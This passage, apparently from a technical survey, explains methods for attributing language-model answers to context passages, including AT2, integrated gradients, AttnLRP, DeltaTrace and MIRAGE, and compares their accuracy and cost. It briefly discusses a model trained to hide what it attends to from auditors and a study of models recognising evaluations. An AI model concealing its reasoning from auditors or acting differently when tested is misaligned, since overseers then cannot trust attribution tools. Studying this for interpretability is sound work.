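| MiniCPM-o 4.5, video | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, audio | 0.136 | 0.169 | 0.189 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, text and images | 0.105 | 0.432 | 0.451 |

On Qwen2.5-Omni, equal weights recovered 77 to 96% of the leave-one-out effect, and training added little. On MiniCPM-o with text and images, equal weights recovered less than a quarter of the leave-one-out effect. Their effect was 0.105, compared with 0.248 for a simple comparison of meaning between the answer and each quote, and 0.432 for learned weights.

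The default had an advantage on Qwen2.5-Omni because Yan and colleagues had chosen its layers by running removal tests on video questions with that model. The choice suited MiniCPM-o less well. The trained version put only about a fifth of its total weight on the late layers in MiniCPM-o, compared with about a third in Qwen2.5-Omni. MiniCPM-o's attention contained the information, but mostly in heads that the default ignored. The default also found influential passages with a third model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, but how much it missed there is unclear because there were no trained weights for comparison.

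Learned weights clearly beat leave-one-out only for video on MiniCPM-o. Neighbouring seconds of video show much the same thing, so hiding one second barely changes the answer, just as hiding one of two documents that state the same fact barely changes it. The learned weights probably avoid this problem because they are trained on ablations that hide half of the clip at once.

Learned head weights also corrected a bias towards long passages. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a quote's default score, summed over its tokens, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with its length in tokens, while the effects measured by leave-one-out had a correlation of only 0.09. Dividing each score by the length overcorrected, giving a correlation of −0.60, and made the rankings less accurate. With learned weights, the correlation was 0.08 without dividing by length.

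These gains may be larger than a developer would see with general training data, because Yan and colleagues scored each question with weights learned from other questions in the same dataset.

Whether training improves agreement with people depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the default ranked a quote that people marked as evidence above an unmarked one with probability 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the trained version and 0.72 for leave-one-out. An F1 score measures how well the quotes that OmniTrace finally lists as sources match the marked ones. Training raised this score only from 0.48 to 0.50 on Qwen2.5-Omni, but from 0.26 to 0.56 on MiniCPM-o. For a tool that only has to point readers to supporting passages, equal weights may be enough if the chosen layers suit the model.

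### When training pays for itself

Training on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs 32 passes for every answer, so AT2 has paid for itself after

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 32}{32} = 2{,}000 \text{ answers}$$

Including AT2's own work on each answer, at most half a forward pass, moves the break-even point to about 2,030 answers.

For a million answers, ContextCite would need 32 million passes. AT2 would need 64,000 for training and at most 500,000 for scoring, in total less than 2% as many. Compared with running 256 ablations per answer, AT2 needs fewer passes overall after about 250 answers. According to figures from Kang and colleagues, halving the training set would halve the number of training passes with a small loss of accuracy.

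Counting passes understates how much computation AT2 saves on long contexts. The training prompts from Dolly 15k had at most 10,000 characters, whereas per-answer ablations run on whatever context the user supplies. If that context is ten times as long, each of the 32 passes takes at least ten times as much computation, and AT2 saves computation overall after 200 answers or fewer. This assumes that coefficients learned on short contexts still work on long ones.

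Training takes little compute. Kang and colleagues needed about 4.5 hours on one GPU for 2,000 examples. Cohen-Wang's *AT2*, a software package for the method, provides ready-made coefficients for a few popular models, so users of those models don't need to do any training.

A new model needs new coefficients because its heads do different things. Fine-tuned versions of one model might share coefficients, since Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads stay largely the same after fine-tuning, but none of the three studies tested whether sharing works. For a researcher with a few hundred answers to examine, or a team that changes models every few weeks, running ablations for each answer may still take less computation than learning coefficients.

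### What learned weights settle in the dispute

AT2's results show that attention weights, given suitable coefficients, can predict the effect of removing part of the input about as well as dozens of ablations per answer. This contradicts the claim, made in the 2019 dispute, that attention cannot predict such effects. The results are still consistent with Serrano and Smith's finding that attention is a noisy predictor, because much of the noise came from treating a few weights as the whole signal.

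AT2 also reverses the earlier result that gradients predict better than attention, at least for the simple gradient it was compared with. The results are closer on images, where AttnLRP, which also works backwards through the network, nearly matched learned weights on LDS. The case for learned weights over the best backward methods therefore depends more on speed than on accuracy.

These experiments don't change the evidence for the other claims. They don't show that a model's attention is the only pattern that could have produced its answer, and nobody asked readers whether the scores made sense to them or helped them find errors.

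Learned weights also offer limited protection against a developer who trains a model to hide what it attends to, as Pruthi and colleagues did. Coefficients fitted before that training would probably fail on the resulting model. New ablations would still measure the true effects, and refitting the coefficients to them might find a signal in other heads. But if the model passes the information through neighbouring tokens, attention to the passage may carry too little signal for any coefficients to recover. An auditor who can run new ablations could also use their results directly for attribution, without learned weights.

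The coefficients do not explain how the model works either. Heads that attend to the same tokens are interchangeable as predictors, and training may put the weight on one or split it among several. In OmniTrace, about half of the learned weights on Qwen2.5-Omni were negative, which doesn't mean that half of the heads make the answer less likely. A head can have a large coefficient because its attention correlates with a passage's effect, even if other heads do the copying.

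### Where learned scores go wrong

AT2 is trained on masked tokens, and its main tests also mask tokens, so some of its success may come from predicting the quirks of masking rather than the effect of a missing document. These quirks can be large. When Yan and colleagues replaced the tokens of a random quote with copies of their average vector, the answer's log-probability fell by 1.70 nats per token, regardless of which quote they replaced. Using blank text instead lowered it by 0.03 nats per token.

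Learned weights also worked with the blank placeholders in OmniTrace, so the approach doesn't depend on masking attention. But OmniTrace, too, trained and tested its weights with the same kind of removal. Training with masks and testing with deleted text would be more convincing, and the HotpotQA experiment comes closest to that. AT2 also does less well in some later tests with evidence planted in long contexts.

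Interactions between passages cause a different kind of error. AT2 uses attention from a single run with the full context, which doesn't show what the model would do if a passage were missing. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the heads with large coefficients give the first 0.40 of their attention and the second 0.05. AT2 scores the first document eight times as high, even if either one alone would produce the same answer. ContextCite would score both about equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list interactions as a limitation of using attention weights as features, and suggest that better accuracy may require other features and more computation.

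They also point out that attention helps the model assign probabilities to all possible next words, not only the one it writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text relevant to both. In a search product, one page might say that a shop opens on Tuesday and another that it opens on Wednesday. If the model writes "Tuesday", its heads may have attended to both pages, and AT2 could list both as sources. Removing the second page would make "Tuesday" more likely, so that page's true influence is negative. A negative coefficient helps only if some head reliably attends to the rejected alternative and not to the chosen one.

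The correlation loss also limits how the scores can be interpreted. Doubling every coefficient leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular fall in log-probability, and scores from different answers are not comparable. If the model could produce the answer without the passages, removing any one of them would have almost no effect, but AT2 would still rank one of them first because it is not trained to indicate that no passage mattered.

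The total attention on the passages may help here. With OmniTrace's default on Qwen2.5-Omni, the rank correlation between a sentence's total attention to the passages and how much the sentence depended on them was 0.60 for audio and for text with images, but only 0.26 for video.

Another difficulty is wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want to trace. Kang and colleagues trained only on examples the model had answered correctly, and they warn that the scores may be less reliable elsewhere. In their tests, the match between predicted and measured effects stayed steady through reasoning that ended in a correct answer, but got worse after about the first fifth of the text when the answer was wrong. The choice of training examples could explain this, or attention may be a poorer guide when a model makes mistakes. Training on wrong answers as well would help distinguish these explanations.

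## Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient needs no training, whereas AT2 takes tens of thousands of model passes to train before it can score an answer. A gradient also reflects all the computation between the documents and the answer, including the MLP layers, which attention weights leave out. But it measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, and removing a passage is a large change.

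### From a gradient to a score

A language model first turns each context token j into an input vector xⱼ, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Let F be the log-probability of one answer token. The gradient gⱼ is the list of derivatives of F with respect to those 4,096 numbers. For a small change δ to the vector,

$$F(x_j + \delta) \approx F(x_j) + g_j \cdot \delta$$

A single backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input and computes the gradients for every context token.

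There are two common ways to turn gⱼ into a score. One is to take its length, or norm. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the norm measures the largest effect that a change of a fixed small size, in any direction, could have on the output. The other is input-times-gradient, the dot product of xⱼ and gⱼ. Setting δ to −xⱼ in the formula shows that this product estimates how far F would fall if the token's vector became zero.

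| Token | Input vector | Gradient | Norm | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.8) | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| B | (−1, 2) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | −1.10 |

The norm ranks A above B and makes both look helpful. By the other score, blanking B would raise the log-probability by about 1.1, so B is a distraction. A norm measures only how sensitive the answer is to a token, so a passage that contradicts the answer may score as high as one that states it.

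For a whole sentence, the usual target is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass is enough. If the score is a gradient norm, the result depends on whether the gradients are added before or after taking norms. Suppose a context token has a gradient of (1, 0) for one answer token and (−1, 0) for the next. Adding the gradients first gives a norm of 0, while taking each norm first and then adding gives 2 and needs two backward passes.

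Summing signed scores over the tokens of a passage can cause similar cancellation. The total estimates the net effect, so a passage with strong effects in both directions can score near zero. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* therefore uses two measures for each segment, the overall size of the scores and how consistent their direction is.

### When the output has flattened

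A gradient can be zero for an input that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so input-times-gradient is also 0, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation.

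When two documents state the same fact, the gradient can be zero for both. Let a and b represent the documents, and let the output be F(a + b), where F increases until its input reaches 1 and is constant after that. At a = b = 1, the sum is 2, so both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out also gives both documents a score of zero, because removing either one lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged.

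Confident predictions cause a milder form of saturation. If the model gives its chosen token a probability p, the gradient of log p contains the factor 1 − p, which is 0.4 at a probability of 0.6 but only 0.01 at 0.99. For a single token, this factor shrinks every passage's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. In a score for a whole sentence, however, the words the model was unsure of count most. A date copied with confidence from a document might contribute almost nothing, while an uncertain choice between "the" and "a" dominates. Taking the gradient of the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), removes this factor, but not any saturation deeper in the network.

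### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, measures the gradient at many points between an uninformative baseline x′ and the real input x. For token j,

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big) \, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The two duplicate documents get 0.5 each.

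Software replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_j \approx (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_j} F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)$$

In the example, five points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

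The exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which gives a check on the approximate scores. If the answer's log-probability is −2 with the documents and −10 with the baseline in their place, the exact scores must sum to 8 nats. If the approximate scores have a very different total, the number of steps m is too small.

Completeness is one of several axioms behind the method. Others require that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, and that inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives such inputs equal scores. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof that singles out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

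The axioms also don't guarantee that an input's score matches the effect of removing it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is always the smaller one along the path. They call the choice between this and an equal split somewhat subjective. For context attribution, the second input's score of 0 is an error, because setting that input to zero would take the output to zero, just as removing either of two documents can ruin an answer that needs both.

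### Choosing the baseline

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zero vectors. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is a natural limit, though they admit that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input. Others use a padding token's vector. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) proposes the mask token where one exists, because models like BERT learn to handle it during training. Models that generate text from left to right usually have no such token. Bau Lab's course notes also list average vectors and random text as options, and state that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically.

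The best baseline for context attribution is the input left after the removal whose effect one wants to predict. If the passages will be masked with a certain filler, the baseline should contain that filler in their place and leave the question and answer unchanged. Suppose blanking the passages lowers the answer's log-probability by 8 nats, and blanking both the passages and the question lowers it by 28. If the baseline blanks both, the 28 nats are split between the question and the passages, and the passage scores no longer add up to the effect of removing the passages alone.

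The filler can itself disrupt the model's output, as average vectors did when Yan and colleagues used them to hide quotes. Integrated gradients would include this disruption in the attributions as if it came from lost evidence, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to the full difference in output between the original input and the baseline.

Published uses of integrated gradients don't always follow the formula. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looked for the words that led Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test instead of real use. It averaged gradients over 50 steps and multiplied them by the original input vectors, which matches the formula only if the baseline is zero. It also set the gradients for the surrounding instructions to zero, so the remaining scores may not add up to the change in the output.

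### Path points that match no word

Halfway between the vector for "good" and a padding vector lies a point that is no word's vector. The model never saw such inputs in training, so its gradients there may say little about how it handles text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays close to real words:

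1. Start at the word's vector and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Adjust each neighbour so that every coordinate lies between the current word and the baseline.
3. Move to the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from that neighbour for a fixed number of steps.

The score adds up each gradient times the step taken, so completeness still holds. Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three BERT-type models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced the highest-scoring fifth of words with zero padding and measured the change in log-probability. For DistilBERT on short reviews, the change was −0.95 with the straight path and −1.22 with the new one. The new method scored better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on long reviews, where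 the new path was also closer to real words than the straight path, so closeness alone doesn't ensure better scores.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues that a path through real words can change a sentence's meaning. Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, so a path from "good" might pass near "bad". *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) uses a different curved path and reports gains on almost all metrics in sentiment classification and question answering.

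### Whether the path earns its cost

Liu and colleagues compared the plain straight-line method with scores that need only one backward pass. They tested six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two tasks: predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and translating from German. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the average fall in the correct token's log-probability. The table gives the results for the three larger models, with LAMBADA first and translation second.

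| Method | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.18 |
| Gradient norm | 1.16, 0.78 | 1.34, 1.01 | 1.78, 1.06 |
| Input times gradient | 1.12, 0.77 | 1.39, 1.11 | 1.70, 1.17 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 0.69, 0.61 | 1.39, 1.12 | 1.50, 1.34 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17, 0.80 | 1.41, 1.15 | 1.81, 1.20 |

Across the six models, integrated gradients was clearly worse than input-times-gradient in six of the twelve comparisons, about equal in five and better in one, despite using about 20 times the computation. More steps might have helped, since Sundararajan and colleagues needed many for translation. The gradient norm beat input-times-gradient in six comparisons and lost to it in six.

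Fisher Scope, a method that Liu and colleagues introduce, also uses a gradient norm, but for the whole distribution over possible next tokens. It finds the direction in which a small change to the model's final vector would alter that distribution most, and takes the gradient along it. Fisher Scope or a related score for the model's confidence significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve comparisons. This is surprising because neither uses the correct token, while the test measures only that token's probability. These tests all scored single tokens for a single prediction, so they do not show how the methods rank whole passages.

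### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance propagation deals with saturation in a single backward pass. It divides the model's raw score for the output token among the units of the layer below, then divides those shares among the units of the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the input. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in every layer add up to the original score. Early versions for transformers handled the attention blocks but skipped the MLP layers. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for attention and the other parts of the network.

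*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* describes an efficient implementation in which the score is the input times a modified gradient. The backward pass runs as usual but uses different local slopes. For example, relevance passes unchanged through an activation function g with input z, which amounts to replacing the derivative g′(z) with g(z)/z. If a network contained the saturating function as one operation, the slope at x = 2 would be 1/2 instead of 0, and the score would be 2 × 1/2 = 1.

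The drawback is that the score depends on how the network computes its output. Written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the same function contains a maximum whose input is −1 and whose output is 0. The modified slope is then 0/(−1) = 0, and x gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected relevance propagation for this reason, giving an example of two equivalent networks that get different scores. The objection matters less when comparing passages within one model, because the implementation doesn't change. In image tests by Kang and colleagues, AttnLRP also predicted the effects of removal better than the plain gradient did.

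### Time and memory on a long context

*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb for training. The table applies this ratio to an answer with 20 sentences.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, whole answer | 1 | 1 | 3 |
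| Gradient, each sentence | 1 | 20 | 41 |
| Integrated gradients, whole answer, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Integrated gradients, each sentence, 50 steps | 50 | 1,000 | 2,050 |
| ContextCite, every sentence | 32 | 0 | 32 |

Integrated gradients therefore takes more computation than the ablations it might replace. The plain gradient takes much less for a whole answer, but it loses this advantage if a reader wants separate sources for every sentence, because the same 32 ablations can be reused for each one.

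The rule of thumb may overstate the time a backward pass takes, because attribution doesn't need gradients for the model's weights, and computing those gradients is much of the work in training. With weight gradients switched off, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for a backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass on one example. The saving should shrink on long contexts, where attention takes up most of the time. Attention multiplies token vectors with one another, and skipping the weight gradients doesn't shorten that step.

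*GRADE* (2026), which uses gradients to detect gaps in a model's knowledge, reports that a backward pass added at most 2.6% to the time for each reasoning step on maths problems. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it added 0.063 seconds, or 2.2%, which implies that each step took nearly 3 seconds. That is long for one forward pass over a short text, so it probably includes the time spent generating the step token by token.

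Memory is often the tighter limit. A backward pass needs the intermediate vectors from the forward pass. For a model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, 100,000 context tokens and two bytes per number, one vector per token and layer takes

$$32 \times 100{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 26 \text{ billion bytes}$$

or 26 GB. Each layer produces the equivalent of more than ten such vectors per token, so storing everything would take over 260 GB. Gradient checkpointing stores only each layer's input and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This brings the requirement back to about 26 GB plus the working memory for one layer, in exchange for roughly one more forward pass.

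In a training setup with checkpointing, *StreamBP* (2025) measured about 14 GB of intermediate results for Qwen3-4B on 8,192 tokens, plus 16 GB for the weights and their gradients. Attribution doesn't need the weight gradients or the raw vocabulary scores at positions outside the answer, and those scores take a lot of memory in training. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of integrated gradients steps if the software runs them one at a time and keeps only a running total.

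### Long answers and written reasoning

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours for an answer of 5,000 tokens. It takes this long because it is run separately for each answer token. It also ran out of memory on most of the paper's test examples, on five GPUs with 400 GB of memory in total. If only the total scores for the whole answer matter, one run is enough, because integrated gradients is linear, so the scores for a sum of log-probabilities equal the sum of the scores for each.

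A total attribution score leaves out influence that passes through the model's own earlier words. For example, a model may write a birth year of 1990 and then use it to calculate an age of 34. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. For each generated token, CAGE scores every earlier token, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

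Suppose "1990" gets 0.9 of its score from the document and 0.1 from the question, while "34" gets 0.7 from "1990", 0.1 from the document and 0.2 from the question. The document's direct share of "34" is only 0.1. Adding the route through "1990" raises it to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73. With A as the matrix of all such shares, the total over every route is

$$Y = A (I - A)^{-1}$$

Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over adding up direct scores. They drop negative scores because signs that flip from step to step would make the totals unstable, so CAGE can't identify a passage that made the answer less likely. CAGE also needs separate scores for every generated token or sentence, which again requires many backward passes.

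The problem is worse with reasoning models. Pan and colleagues applied AttnLRP to answers from Qwen3-8B and found that the written reasoning received about 80% of the total score, rising to over 90% as it got longer. When the model answered directly, 26% of the true evidence ranked in the top tenth of input tokens, but with long reasoning less than 10% did.

FlashTrace avoids gradients. It first sums the attention weights over the whole answer, so that it processes each context vector only once, and then measures how much each token's weighted vectors add to a layer's output. It repeats the calculation with the reasoning as the target, giving more weight to the parts that mattered for the answer. For a 5,000-token target, it took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

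### Splitting the measured change

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the backward pass but uses it to attribute the actual effect of removing the context. The method runs the model once with the original context and once with every context token replaced with an end-of-text token. A single backward pass then divides the difference in the answer's log-probability among the tokens. The slope it uses for each operation is the change in output between the two runs divided by the change in input.

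In the saturation example, x goes from 0 to 2, the input to the maximum goes from 1 to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The slope of the maximum is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5. Each of the two subtractions contributes a factor of −1, so the overall slope is also 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. When both factors of a product change, as attention weights and value vectors do, the method splits their joint effect equally. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 3, the output rises by 1.6, and the method attributes 0.8 to each.

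DeltaTrace's scores keep their signs and add up to the measured change, as integrated gradients would with enough steps, but computing them takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used 18.8 GB of memory, including the model. FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used 21.5 GB.

Liang and colleagues then masked tokens in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the answer's log-probability fell. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks, including the three that asked for several values of one key. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which asked the model to look up several keys. They masked tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which may have helped DeltaTrace. On Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a running memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on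 9 of the 13 tasks. These layers have no ordinary attention weights to average, so methods that can pass through them have an advantage, which will probably matter more as such designs spread.

The comparison with AttnLRP is less settled. On a task that requires following variable assignments through a text, Pan and colleagues found that AttnLRP's top tenth of tokens contained 21% of the evidence. Liang and colleagues got 83% with the same model, examples and budget. They scored only the final answer and ranked only tokens in the body of the text, which may explain the gap. Averaged over four versions of the task, AttnLRP recovered 79% in their tests, compared with 77% for FlashTrace and 88% for DeltaTrace. On questions that need facts from several documents, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of cases, compared with 85.4% for DeltaTrace.

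These tests check the order of the scores more than their size. DeltaTrace divides up the effect of masking the whole context, so a score of 2 nats for a passage doesn't mean that removing only that passage would lower the log-probability by 2. Two documents that state the same fact would share the credit, even if removing either one alone changed nothing.

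## Contrastive saliency and the MIRAGE method

The gradient of a token's log-probability reflects everything that made the token likely, including grammar. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with GPT-2's prediction of "barking" after the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". Input-times-gradient usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out verbs that don't end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" and not "crying" or "walking".

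Contrastive saliency takes the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the token it produced and an alternative token. If the model produced "barking" and the alternative is "crying", the input word "dog" gets a high score, since dogs bark more often than they cry. If the alternative is "walking", "stop" gets a high score, since it suggests that the next word is something unwelcome. Similarly, a reader tracing an opening time to its source wants to know why the model wrote "Tuesday" instead of "Wednesday", not why it wrote the name of a day.

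### One token instead of another

Let z(y) be the model's raw score for token y before the softmax, and let y′ be the alternative. The contrastive gradient for context token j is

$$g^*_j = \nabla_{x_j} \big( z(y) - z(y') \big)$$

Yin and Neubig turn the contrastive gradient into a score as they would an ordinary gradient, by taking its norm or its dot product with the input vector. The softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total, so z(y) − z(y′) equals log p(y) − log p(y′). The contrastive gradient therefore shows what would change the ratio of the two probabilities.

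The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so evidence that favours both tokens equally cancels. The table gives an example with made-up numbers. The norm here is the sum of absolute values, as in Yin and Neubig's version.

| Context token | Gradient for "barking" | Gradient for "crying" | Ordinary norm | Contrastive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 | 0 |
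| dog | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 |

The ordinary norm ranks "from" first, and the contrastive norm ranks "dog" first.

To test the method, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which word should decide between the two versions, and in this pair it is "Katherine". With GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones. This advantage usually grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction, which is encouraging for long contexts, although the tests used only single sentences.

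Ten graduate students in machine learning also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, making 4,000 guesses in total. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with input-times-gradient and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With explanations that erased one word at a time, they were right 63.1% of the time using the ordinary version and 64.6% using the contrastive one. The students found the contrastive erasure scores useful in 65% of cases, compared with 47% for the ordinary ones, although accuracy differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

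Neither test measures influence. The first gives a method a higher score for highlighting the word the model should have used, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as evidence of faithfulness. The second measures how well people can predict the model's output.

### Letting the model supply the alternative

For a generated answer, the alternative token must be chosen from tens of thousands. PECoRe, the method that Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) present in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, uses the token that the model would have generated without the context.

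PECoRe was developed for translation, where the context is the preceding sentences. In one example, a model with context translates a question into French as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", using the feminine word for "they". PECoRe keeps the first part, "Sont-", removes the context and lets the model predict the next word, which is now "ils", the masculine form. PECoRe then looks for the words in the context that favoured "elles" over "ils".

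Most words in a translation don't depend on earlier sentences, so PECoRe first has to find those that do. It runs the finished translation through the model with and without the context and compares the two distributions over possible next tokens at each position. The best measure of this shift in its tests was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P_{\text{no-ctx}}) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{ctx}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y)}$$

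The KL divergence is zero if the distributions with and without the context are identical. Suppose the model gives "elles" a probability of 0.9 and "ils" 0.1 with the context, but 0.2 and 0.8 without it. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125, or 1.15 nats.

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on 650 English-French translations in which people had marked context-dependent words and the cues that explain them. KL divergence identified the context-dependent words at least as well as measures that use only the probability of the chosen token. The share of gradient saliency on the context identified them poorly, so a token can draw heavily on the context overall without changing when the context is removed.

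"Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation" compared contrastive gradients with attention weights for finding context cues. The gradients were the most robust, though results varied widely between examples. The best attention head, identifiable only with human labels, lost the most accuracy when PECoRe had to find the context-dependent words itself.

They then ran PECoRe on translations without human labels. In one, the model turned a rugby score of 26-00 into "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to "10:00" in the previous sentence, the games' start time. The start time influenced how the model wrote the score but is not evidence of what the score was.

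### From shifted tokens to citations

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapt PECoRe to answers from retrieved documents. Their method, MIRAGE, has eight steps:

1. Let the model answer the question with the documents in the prompt, and keep the distribution at each answer token.
2. Run the same answer through the model again with the question but without the documents.
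3. For each answer token i, compute the KL divergence mᵢ between the two distributions.
4. Select the tokens whose divergence is above a threshold.
5. For each selected token yᵢ, find the token yᵢ′ that the model would write at that point without the documents.
6. Put the documents back and compute a contrastive gradient for every context token.
7. Keep the context tokens with the highest scores.
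8. Cite the documents that contain them, and merge the citations of all the selected tokens in a sentence.

The score of context token j in step 6 is

$$a^i_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_j} \big( p(y_i) - p(y'_i) \big) \big\rVert$$

In the paper's illustration, the model writes "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents. The word "few" in the first document gets a high score for this choice, so MIRAGE cites that document.

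Qi and colleagues compute both probabilities with the documents in the prompt. One version of PECoRe instead subtracts the token's probability without the context from its probability with it. The probability without the context doesn't depend on the context tokens, so its gradient with respect to them is zero, and the score reduces to an ordinary gradient norm.

MIRAGE's own contrast can also be weak, because it uses probabilities where Yin and Neubig use raw scores. The gradient of a softmax probability is

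$$\nabla p(y) = p(y) \sum_k p(k) \big( \nabla z(y) - \nabla z(k) \big)$$

so each alternative k counts in proportion to its probability with the documents present. Suppose the model gives "Tuesday" 0.90, "Wednesday" 0.09 and "Monday" 0.001, and would have written "Monday" without the documents. In the gradient of p(Tuesday) − p(Monday), the comparison with "Wednesday" has a weight of 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.081. The comparison with "Monday" has a weight of 2 × 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0018, which is 45 times smaller. The score therefore mostly reflects why the model preferred Tuesday to Wednesday, although MIRAGE chose "Monday" as the alternative.

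The formula fails if the model would have written the same token without the documents, because it then subtracts the token's probability from itself and every score is zero. This can happen even at a selected token, for example if the documents raise its probability from 0.4 to 0.99. An implementation needs to compare these tokens with a different alternative.

Taking the norm also discards the sign, so MIRAGE, like AT2, may cite a page that gives the day as Wednesday as a source for "Tuesday". Yin and Neubig left the norm out of their user study partly because it doesn't show direction. Their dot-product version would keep the sign.

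For step 7, Qi and colleagues tried keeping the top three tokens and keeping the "top 5%". The 5% probably refers to the range of scores, not the number of tokens, because this rule gave more precise citations than the top three, and 5% of the tokens in five documents would usually be far more than three. In most cases only a handful of context tokens have high scores, so a rule that adapts to the gap between them and the rest makes sense.

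### A threshold relative to the answer

MIRAGE has two ways to set the threshold in step 4. The calibrated version uses a fixed value chosen to agree best with a set of human labels. The uncalibrated version needs no labels and uses the mean of the answer's divergences plus one standard deviation, a rule from PECoRe.

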